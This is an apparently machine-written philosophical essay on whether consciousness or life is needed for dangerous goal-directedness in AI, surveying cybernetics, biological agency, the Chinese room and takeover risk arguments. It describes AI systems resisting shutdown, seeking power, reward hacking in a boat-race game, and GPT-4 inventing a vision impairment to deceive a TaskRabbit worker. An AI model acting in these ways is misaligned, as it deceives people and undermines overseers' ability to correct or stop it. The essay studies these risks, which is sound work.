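# Which Kinds of Goal-Directedness Make AI Systems Dangerous, Whether or Not They Are Conscious

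## The question and the terms it needs

A heat-seeking missile turns towards an aircraft's hot exhaust, and turns again when the aircraft swerves. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs broken by random tumbles, and tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting richer, so on the whole it drifts towards food. All three show goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system's behaviour tends towards a particular outcome. Only the missile is plainly dangerous because of its goal-directedness. An engineer or a biologist can explain what each does without supposing that it feels anything.

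AI systems can show the same mixture of features. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and taking many steps to complete a task. AI safety researchers worry that a capable enough agent might pursue an outcome nobody wants and evade people's attempts to stop it. The question is which features of its behaviour or make-up would justify this worry. Candidates include returning to a task after an obstacle, finding another route to the same result, gathering money and computing power, keeping itself running, and having an internal representation of what it is working towards. An older question is whether any of these features requires consciousness or life.

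### Conscious, an agent, dangerous

Interiority means having an inner point of view: experience, feeling, or anything that matters to the system itself. It is close to what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes as the "what it is like" quality of experience, a phrase from Thomas Nagel. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and controlling action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds sentience, which is experience that is pleasant or unpleasant. Interiority includes phenomenal consciousness and sentience but not access consciousness. A program that consults its memory before it acts has information available for control, but that alone does not settle whether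 the program experiences anything.

People often confuse whether a machine is conscious, whether it is an agent, and whether it is dangerous, but something can have one of these properties without another. A newborn mouse is probably conscious but harmless, and a leaking gas main is dangerous without being an agent. A chess program is also harmless, but it is an agent by the definition that Grey and Segerie (2025) adopt in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, because it steers reliably towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Their definition concerns only observable behaviour, so it does not imply that the program wants to win. (The program would not count as an agent under stricter accounts of minimal agency, the least a system must have to count as acting rather than merely being moved.) Grey and Segerie also hold that agency is not risky in itself but becomes dangerous when combined with other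 abilities, such as deception or awareness of being tested.

Much of the AI safety literature treats consciousness as a distraction. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car has experiences. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) cites trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash while optimising for speed and profit, and warns that treating AI as dangerous only once it is conscious delays action on harm already happening. The car example shows that an injury is no worse if the machine that caused it is conscious, but it leaves open whether consciousness influences which machines cause injuries.

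Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that consciousness does have some bearing on safety. Partly for this reason, Hoel proposes AI architectures to which no theory of consciousness could plausibly apply. Hoel argues that a system with a justified belief that it is not conscious would have no self-centred reason to refuse a shutdown, whereas one that believed it was conscious might reason, on utilitarian grounds, that its own welfare and that of its copies outweighed ours. Hoel grants that a non-conscious system could still deceive people undetectably, engage in reward hacking (earning a high score by means its designers did not intend), or resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, such as some greater good.

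In this argument, the system's belief about itself drives its behaviour. An unconscious system could reach the same dangerous conclusions if its training led it to describe and treat itself as conscious. Hoel wants the belief to be justified, presumably because a clever system might notice if it were unfounded, so whether the system is actually conscious still matters indirectly. But this doesn't mean that a machine must feel something before it can do harm.

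### Purpose without reference to minds

The idea that a machine can have a purpose of its own is older than AI. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed this idea into a general account with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and that account helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

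Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but moves towards no final condition, and a gun may serve its owner's purpose but can just as well be fired at random, so neither is intrinsically purposeful. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is, because it works by negative feedback. Its remaining distance from the goal controls its output, and signals from the target hold back movements that would overshoot it.

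A large part of Rosenblueth and colleagues' case for treating machines and organisms alike was that feedback can fail in much the same way in both. If a machine overcorrects, each swing causes a bigger one in the other direction until the machine misses its target. When patients with disease of the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand likewise swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers also graded feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

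The definition does not mention a mind, although Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did defend the concept of purpose by pointing to human voluntary action. They admitted that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, and how much the definition depends on the interpreter is still disputed. Feedback gives a good reason to think that purpose does not require feeling, but it gives almost no help in deciding which purposeful machines to fear, because a thermostat works by negative feedback just as the torpedo does.

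### The risk argument, and where goals enter it

The standard argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic has many versions. Here is its basic form, with a mark at each step that relies on the notion of a goal.

1. Someone builds a highly capable AI system that pursues some outcome. (*goal*)
2. That outcome conflicts with what people want. (*goal*)
3. People try to correct the system or switch it off. This would make the outcome less likely, so the system works around them. (*goal*)
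4. The system is capable enough to succeed.
5. People lose control for good, with catastrophic results.

Proponents deliberately leave consciousness off the list. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, says that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the debate, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also state that the argument does not assume AI systems will be conscious, become persons, or have humanlike beliefs and desires. They say it does assume that the systems will have goals of some kind, and that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny.

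Bales and colleagues describe two ways the conflict of outcomes can arise without malice on anyone's part. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game they rewarded points, and the system steered in circles to collect them instead of winning the race. Second, even when the reward is sound, the system may learn something that fits only its training. A system that learned to pick up shields as protection from monsters kept picking them up where there were no monsters. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not necessarily fix the problem. Critics reply that a mind able to reflect on its goals would revise the arbitrary ones. Bales and colleagues answer that plenty of people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals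 in this way.

A conflict also has to be serious before the rest of the argument follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals are not quite what we would wish, and nobody need lose sleep over it. Thorstad works from a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in six premises:

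- It will become possible and affordable, by 2070, to build powerful agentic systems.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems, meaning roughly those whose goals are the ones we intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity is entirely disempowered.
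- That will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad objects to the premises about power-seeking and the difficulty of alignment, which depend more than the others on what the systems' goals are like. Defenders usually support both premises by appealing to instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with nearly any other goal. Thorstad also remarks that many such defences assume artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, which may not be obvious.

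The literature is divided over the word "goal". The Future of Life Institute says machines obviously have goals "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", and gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models as such have no autonomous goals, and that the usual arguments for existential risk do not apply to real-world intelligence. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because someone could agree that the missile has a goal in the narrow sense and still deny that a language model has one of its own. That person would then need to settle which sense of "goal" the three marked steps require, a question that is easy to miss when the word is used vaguely.

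Advanced AI may not need goals in either sense. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that people can and should build advanced AI without such goals. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks systems that pursue goals are so useful for complex work that designers will build them deliberately, or training will produce them without their intending it.

### Having an aim and having the ability

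It is tempting to read goals off results: a system that reaches an outcome reliably must be strongly directed towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, show why this is a mistake. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they measure it against what the system could have done:

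$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{score from random actions}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities}-\text{score from random actions}}$$

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower, and a model that could reach 18 cm by measuring as carefully as it can builds one of 16.5 cm. It achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 3 cm gain over random choices, so its goal-directedness is one half. A second model that measures badly and can't do better than 16.5 cm builds the same tower but scores 1, because it did as well as it could.

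Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Those models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction does not depend on them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model walk through grids towards a goal square, and its moves got worse as the grids became larger and more cluttered. That is a poor reason to think the model had a weaker aim in the larger grids because, as they point out, consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

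A very capable system with no aim is therefore different from a weak system with a firm aim. A model that could write destructive software, but does nothing until someone asks, is dangerous mainly because of the person asking. A thermostat pursues one outcome for decades, but all it can do is switch a heater. *SysAdmin* (2026), which measures power-seeking in AI models, states that loss of control requires a system with both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same distinction, and treats propensity as how often and why a system uses its capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the deployment setting: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, and what the system has access to and permission to do.

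The missile in the opening examples is more dangerous than the thermostat largely because of its speed and its explosive, which are matters of capability. If the warhead were removed, the guidance would work exactly as before, but most of the danger would be gone.

### Three tests for a criterion

A useful criterion should separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, which negative feedback does not do. A fair test compares two systems with roughly the same skills and access, one with the proposed feature and one without it. Otherwise, any criterion that happens to pick out powerful machines will look good.

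A criterion should also predict what a system will do in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "it pursues the coin" and "it pursues that place" had fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. An account of goals that cannot distinguish such descriptions in advance is of little use for safety, because people worry most about situations in which nobody has yet observed the system, such as when it gains new powers or escapes supervision.

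The remaining test is whether anyone can check the criterion without first settling whether the system is conscious. Scientists do not agree on how to identify consciousness even in living things. Hoel notes that the latest attempt to combine many theories into one probability that an AI is conscious can give anything from 1 to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. Safety engineers cannot wait for that range to narrow. The test allows them to look inside the network as well as at behaviour, because they can find a plan there without deciding whether the system feels anything. Behaviour alone can mislead, and Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with bad goals might behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals. A criterion that failed this test could still be true. Danger might depend on inner experience in some way, but we would then have no current means of telling which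 systems to worry about.

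## The view that real goals need a mind or a living body

The philosopher John Searle thought that at least one kind of danger depends on inner experience. In "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), he reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's warning about machines far cleverer than people. Searle objected that a computer cannot set out to destroy us, because that would take a motive and computers have none. Some biologists and philosophers also deny that computers have real goals, but on the grounds that computers do not keep themselves alive.

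### Searle on malice without a mind

Searle's review draws on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person looks up the characters by shape and copies out the answers the rules prescribe. The answers might satisfy a native speaker, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it also handles symbols purely by their form, so running a program can't be enough for understanding, belief or desire.

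*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a critical reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Searle's argument that a superintelligence's malice has to be real if we are to fear it as maliciously motivated. He wrote, "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." In his view, designers make computers behave as if they had a psychology, but nothing psychological is going on inside. He applied this even to Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He held that Deep Blue did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing, whereas Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight threatened his queen.

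He ruled out computers rising up "all by themselves", out of their own beliefs and desires, but he did not claim that unconscious machines are harmless. He found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer building robots to kill every human in sight, and he agreed that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious.

Many philosophers reject the Chinese room argument. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) distrust the intuition behind it because of the scale of the computation involved. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, performs some 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarise a short essay. By their estimate, a person doing the same calculations by hand, forty hours a week, would need about 500 million years. What seems obvious about one person with a rulebook may not hold for a process of that size. They still deny that language models have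 goals, but on biological grounds that do not depend on the Chinese room.

### What a living thing does for itself

Searle's criterion is almost impossible to apply, because nobody can check a machine for consciousness. The biological version of the view replaces it with self-maintenance, which scientists can look for. Self-maintenance means continually producing and repairing the parts and processes on which one's own existence depends. Unlike a car, which needs a mechanic to replace its worn parts, a living cell replaces its own. It turns nutrients into proteins and fats. Some of the proteins are enzymes that drive the reactions that make more proteins and fats, and the fats form a membrane that holds the mixture together. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this arrangement autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s.

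A candle flame also keeps going by burning fuel, so a steady flow of energy is not enough to set living things apart. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that a cell differs because it uses energy to build constraints, such as enzymes and membranes, which direct chemical reactions to produce further constraints. Each constraint depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other.

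This leaves the cell with a constant problem, which the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) explains, a cell must be open to its surroundings to produce itself but closed to them to remain distinct. It can manage both only by regulating what crosses its membrane as conditions change, and it dies if it regulates badly. On the biological view, goals come from this need to regulate. Some conditions are good for the cell and others bad, whether or not anyone is watching, and no designer had to decide which.

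### Three conditions, and a bacterium that meets them

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned this idea into a test for minimal agency. They started from the idea, shared by existing definitions, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions, which they hold to be each necessary and together sufficient.

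A system is an individual only if it marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container holds it together. Neither is a workplace made up of a desk, lamp and computer, because these things form a unit only for the office worker who finds it useful to group them.

Normativity requires that a system's activity can succeed or fail by a norm the system itself generates. (Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases.) A planet does not meet this requirement, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm that the body generates.

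Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of the activity. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming is good for the kitten, but the cat does it. Barandiaran and colleagues found this condition the hardest to pin down. They could not simply require an agent to supply the energy for its movements, because a gliding bird borrows most of its energy from the wind. Measuring which side has more influence on the other doesn't work well either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in much the same way. They settled for a weaker requirement, that the system sometimes changes the terms on which it interacts with its environment:

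$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is all the conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third introduces an asymmetry, because the system alters *p*, a part of *Q*, during some interval *T*. The diver's muscles alter *p* by pushing off from the cliff edge, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

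Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium, such as *E. coli*, swimming up a sugar gradient. It meets the individuality condition because its metabolism makes the enzymes and membrane that the metabolism needs to keep going, so an observer does not have to decide where the bacterium ends.

The same chemistry gives the bacterium norms. Sugar is good for it because sugar keeps its metabolism going, and a poison is bad for it because the poison may break down its membrane. If the bacterium swims the wrong way for long enough, it starves, and so fails by a standard that no observer set.

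The asymmetry condition concerns what the bacterium contributes to its own movement. Sugar diffuses through the water whatever the bacterium does, but the bacterium changes how its flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate, and this changes how often it tumbles. In the notation above, its tumbling rate is part of *p*. The bacterium registers only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling over time, and has no map or information about its own position. Barandiaran and colleagues do not count sugar seeping through the membrane as an action, even though the cell may benefit just as much from it, because the condition is about activity rather than benefit.

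The biological view doesn't assume that a bacterium feels anything, so it doesn't need Searle's claim that a real goal requires consciousness. But if interiority includes anything that matters to the system itself, a bacterium may have a very minimal form of it, because sugar matters to its survival. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require life either. They hold that life is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings, but they leave open the possibility that other networks of processes, including an animal's habits or an artificial system, could sustain themselves in a similar way.

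### Language models and other algorithms

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same test to ChatGPT and conclude that it completely fails individuality and normativity and partly fails asymmetry. It fails individuality because people build and maintain it, and nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

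The model does not meet the normativity condition because engineers choose the error measure that training reduces, and because the model faces no decay that it would have to act against. Its output can still look purposeful because it learned from a huge body of text that people wrote for their own purposes, and further training kept its answers within bounds that people find sensible. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but deny that it has purposes.

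Barandiaran and Almendros are more hesitant about asymmetry, the condition that an agent be the source of its own activity. A bare language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then runs straight through to its answer. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide himself. But each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, and developers now add memory, planning routines and tools. They grant that these additions bring the model closer to meeting the condition. An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps after a single instruction is much closer still, so this is the part of their verdict that technical change is most likely to undermine.

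One piece of their evidence has also weakened. They argue that the model has no norms of its own because it notices its mistakes only when someone asks. But they also mention that developers have built self-checking into newer "reasoning" models. They could answer that training supplied the standard these models check against. That may be right, but the argument would then depend on where the standard came from rather than on anything the model fails to do.

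Jaeger denies that any algorithm can be an agent. An organism's most basic goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm works on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and computing environment, and Jaeger thinks this holds even for a task as open-ended as finding patterns in a vast body of text.

Jaeger gives two more reasons for this view. First, engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them, and those enzymes work only once they fold into the right shape, which depends on physical conditions throughout the cell that the genes don't specify. Second, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and the problem itself may be unclear, whereas an algorithm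 has only a small world of well-defined data. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, but thinks any such simulation would leave out part of what an organism can do.

### The dispute within biology

Biologists disagree about whether "agency" explains anything, even in bacteria. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, argue that there is no life without agency and count the most basic life processes as one of its levels. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, deny that the concept is justified. According to them, its supporters have claimed that neither the mechanisms of physiology and development nor adaptation by natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne call this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current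 biology.

Their point is easy to see with *E. coli*. A biologist can describe the receptors that detect sugar, the chemical signals that pass from them to the flagella, and the selection that favoured bacteria with this equipment. Calling the bacterium an agent does not obviously add anything to that description.

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that such claims would be bold and would need strong proof, but accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of attacking too broad a target. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a practical view of explanations in terms of goals. They say such explanations can be shorter than ones that follow every step of a mechanism, and can suggest what a part is for, but risk leaving something out.

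The critique is stronger against some versions of the biological view than others. It applies to Jaeger, who has written that living agents break no physical laws but cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry. It applies less to Barandiaran and colleagues, because they define agency by how a system's processes depend on one another and want scientists to study it through the underlying mechanisms.

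If DiFrisco and Gawne are right that mechanisms explain everything a bacterium does, then knowing that a machine lacks agency would help very little in predicting its behavior, and anyone worried about the machine would have to examine its mechanisms directly. If their opponents are right, cells and computers really do differ in agency, but somebody still has to show that this difference affects how much harm a computer can do.

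### Two opposite conclusions about risk

Writers who share the biological premise disagree about what to fear. In the Quanta Magazine essay, the science writer Amanda Gefter argues that popular stories about machines with a will to survive mislead us. In one of these stories, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the suspicious worker that it had a vision impairment. Gefter went back to the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track. Gefter finds the same kind of prompting behind a well-known shutdown experiment.

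Di Paolo told Gefter that to have real concern for its survival, an artificial system would need a body in which every part depended on the others and nothing was guaranteed. He imagined a robot that loses its skills if it does not practise them and overheats if it practises too much. Such a robot would put its own existence before our tasks. It might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow, and you probably couldn't send it to Mars, because it would find the trip too risky. Gefter infers that a truly autonomous AI would be a much worse tool than today's models, and that there is no reason to fear AI developing a will to live and destroying us to avoid being switched off, "Unless, of course, we tell them to."

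*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) starts from the same contrast between organisms and machines. Organisms take energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas present AI systems pursue goals that people assign. Hossaini also agrees that intelligence does not by itself motivate anything. This leads Hossaini to worry about unintelligent machines, because evolution produced agency in bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced intelligence. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini argues that if a machine like that could also produce its own replacements, it might spread like an invasive species and do widespread harm without being intelligent.

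Hossaini therefore proposes engineering standards that would forbid machines to harvest energy directly from their environment. Hossaini also proposes energy audits of digital networks, to look for unexplained flows that might indicate a self-sustaining system, and methods from epidemiology to help contain one.

Hossaini does not identify any machine that already feeds and reproduces itself in this way, so the threat is hypothetical. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, from the same special issue, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) doubt that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and attribute any appearance of it to the people who made them. Hossaini's examples also undercut the idea that agency is what makes a spreading thing dangerous. One of them, smallpox, killed people on an enormous scale without meeting the standard that Hossaini wants regulators to watch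 for. Smallpox is a virus, and Hossaini earlier uses viruses as examples of things that lack agency, since they are inert outside a living cell.

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a language model's lack of agency may be a safety feature, because an assistant that creates its own norms could follow ours but would also be "open to revolt". They call such autonomous agents the most powerful assistants and the most dangerous. On this point they are closer to Hossaini than to Gefter, who allows that a truly autonomous machine might want to take over the world or might only want to talk about the weather.

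### From "no goals of its own" to "no danger"

These writers give a plausible reason to think that a self-maintaining machine could be dangerous, but that is no reason to think other machines are safe. Venom makes a snake dangerous, but a python can kill without it. To conclude that a machine with no goals of its own poses no danger, one would have to show that nothing else about it could lead it to do great harm.

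Searle's argument does not show this, because it concerns only malice. MIRI points out that Bostrom's book never relies on malice, and that Bostrom describes his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. An invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million. The software had no motives, and did something its programmers never intended. As with the driverless car, the danger to people in a machine's path depends on which outcomes it tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so.

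A defender of Searle could reply that faulty software is very different from a machine that forms a plan against us. The mathematician Olle Häggström addresses this point in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* He grants for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires, and calls whatever plays the same role in a computer a "z-desire" (z for zombie). For example, a chess program tunes how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to put a high value on having both rooks on the same file in certain positions, and then move them there, though no programmer told it to. Searle would say that the program has only a z-desire to double its rooks, but it still doubles them. Häggström asks why a far more capable program could not form a z-desire to get rid of people who stood in its way.

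Searle cannot easily answer this, because he conceded that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, which includes forming plans to hurt people. Häggström concludes that Searle must either accept that a computer could form such plans or withdraw the concession. If he withdrew it, he would be predicting what unconscious machines cannot do, and that prediction would need evidence that the Chinese room does not provide. Häggström's reply removes a reason for thinking the catastrophe impossible, but a preference about rooks is weak evidence that a preference for wiping out humanity is at all likely.

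The same reply works against the biological version. Two AI agents with equal skills and equal access to a company's bank account could both empty it, even if only one of them maintained itself as a cell does. That agent might have an extra reason to do so if it needed money to keep going, so self-maintenance could raise the risk, but the lack of it would not protect the company from the other agent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Gefter interviewed for Quanta Magazine, is sceptical about AI survival instincts, but she also warned that AI systems able to get at people's money could do catastrophic harm even if they were only playing a role. The TaskRabbit story can be read the same way. The model made up the vision impairment and the worker believed it, even though Gefter is right that people set up the whole episode.

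The step from "no goals" to "no danger" would still be justified if machines without minds or living bodies could never become capable enough to threaten us. MIRI concedes that we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule out that human-level planning requires it. Jaeger expects algorithms to fall short for biological reasons, and lists common sense among the parts of general intelligence that they cannot handle. His prediction has fared badly, because systems that fail the test of agency that a bacterium passes keep acquiring abilities that were supposed to depend on agency. Barandiaran and Almendros, who share much of Jaeger's outlook, report that language models have passed tests of common sense designed to be hard for them.

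Jaeger may still be right that a symbol gets its meaning from living beings who use it to refer to something in their world, and that the symbols a program arranges get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. But a wrong instruction to a chemical plant would do the same damage whether or not Jaeger's view is correct, so safety engineers can leave the question open.

Consciousness and self-maintenance may matter a great deal for moral status. MIRI compares asking whether AI systems are conscious with asking whether bears are. The answer would change how we ought to treat bears, but probably not the advice to hikers. If nothing can be good or bad for a language model, deleting one does it no wrong. If a future machine had the kind of body Di Paolo describes, people would have to weigh its interests as well as the danger it posed.

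The biological view may also be right about where new goals come from. A bacterium needs no instruction to look for food, because its own chemistry gives it something to pursue for as long as it lives. If current AI systems have no such source of goals, a system that nobody has given a task should sit idle, and the first place to look for trouble will usually be the goals a system was assigned. But training can also produce preferences that nobody asked for. The chess program's makers assigned it the goal of winning, and it developed its preference for doubled rooks during training.

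## The view that persistence and flexibility are enough

On a behavioural account of purpose, a system is goal-directed if it returns to its course after a disturbance and reaches the same end from many starting points. Its material and the origin of its goal do not matter, so a bacterium, whose goals come from its chemistry, and a chess program, whose goals come from its makers and its training, can both count as goal-directed.

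Gerd Sommerhoff gave an early version of this account in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Lee and McShea (2020) report in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that Sommerhoff required a goal-directed system to adapt its behaviour to its target in order to reach it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel then made persistence and flexibility the two marks of goal-directedness. Lee and McShea illustrate both with a homing torpedo. It shows persistence if the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. It shows flexibility by finding the ship whether launched from the south or the west. Nagel's example was the system that keeps human blood at about 90 percent water. When a person drinks a lot, the kidneys take more water out of the blood, and when the person sweats, the muscles release some into it.

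Nagel judged goal-directedness by behaviour partly because nobody can observe the inner program that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought guided goal-directed processes. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, objects that this confuses how we tell whether something has a goal with what it is to have one. That is a fair criticism of Nagel as a philosopher, but safety engineers mostly need a way to tell whether a system has a goal.

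The biologist Daniel McShea keeps Nagel's two marks and adds a theory of what produces them. In his view, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger "field" that steers it back when it strays. The field is the sugar gradient for a bacterium, and the wall for someone groping for a light switch in the dark. *Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012) applies this theory to food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos and human beings. McShea (2023) argues that most evolutionary trends are also goal-directed to some degree. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which defends the same theory, says that goal-directedness "requires no intentionality", so a torpedo can be directed at a ship without having any thought about it.

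### Putting numbers on the two features

Lee and McShea measure persistence by comparing a system's moves with what chance would produce:

$$P=\frac{G/N-R}{1-R}$$

*G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the number of all moves, and *R* is the share of moves that would go towards the goal by chance. A system that always moves towards its goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. For flexibility they use *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the extra distance the system travels for each extra unit of distance between its start and the goal. A system that always takes the shortest path scores 1.

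They tried these measures on recordings of *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel towards a chemical that attracts it. In most of the channel, about 52 percent of the half-second moves went towards the chemical, against 50 percent by chance, so persistence was only about 0.04. Flexibility was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. They also had a person slide a finger over a metal plate forty times to find a heat source hidden underneath. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was significantly higher where the finger could feel the heat. Flexibility was just 0.18.

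The bacterium therefore scored higher than the person on flexibility and lower on persistence. Lee and McShea warn against reading much into this, because the two experiments had so little in common. They draw the more modest conclusions that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that its two components can vary separately. Someone who always keeps a goal in mind but zigzags towards it is persistent without being very flexible, while someone who mostly wanders but occasionally heads straight for the goal is flexible without being very persistent.

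Their measure of flexibility captures only part of the idea. A train on a straight track takes the shortest path to the station from any distance, so it would score a perfect 1, but it can't get round a fallen tree. For safety, the ability to find another route probably matters more than taking the shortest one. AI researchers use a similar measure with a similar gap. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a standard navigation score that divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the agent took, and gives zero if the agent never arrived.

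### Flint's definition

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a more general version that does not depend on movement through space. An optimizing system, in Flint's terms, tends to end up in a small set of target states, *T*, from anywhere in a larger set of states, *B*, called the basin of attraction. It continues to do so if someone disturbs it along the way. In symbols, with *x* for the state of the whole system:

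$$T\subset B,\qquad |T|\ll|B|,\qquad x_0\in B\;\Rightarrow\;x_t\to T$$

A reviewer of the essay noticed that the condition about disturbances follows from the other conditions. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will still reach the target. Whether a system meets the conditions therefore depends mostly on the size and shape of the basin.

One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Builders putting up a house are another example, because they will rebuild a wall if you take it down. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, since moving one in mid-game changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't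 one either, because it stays in its new orbit if you push it out of the old one.

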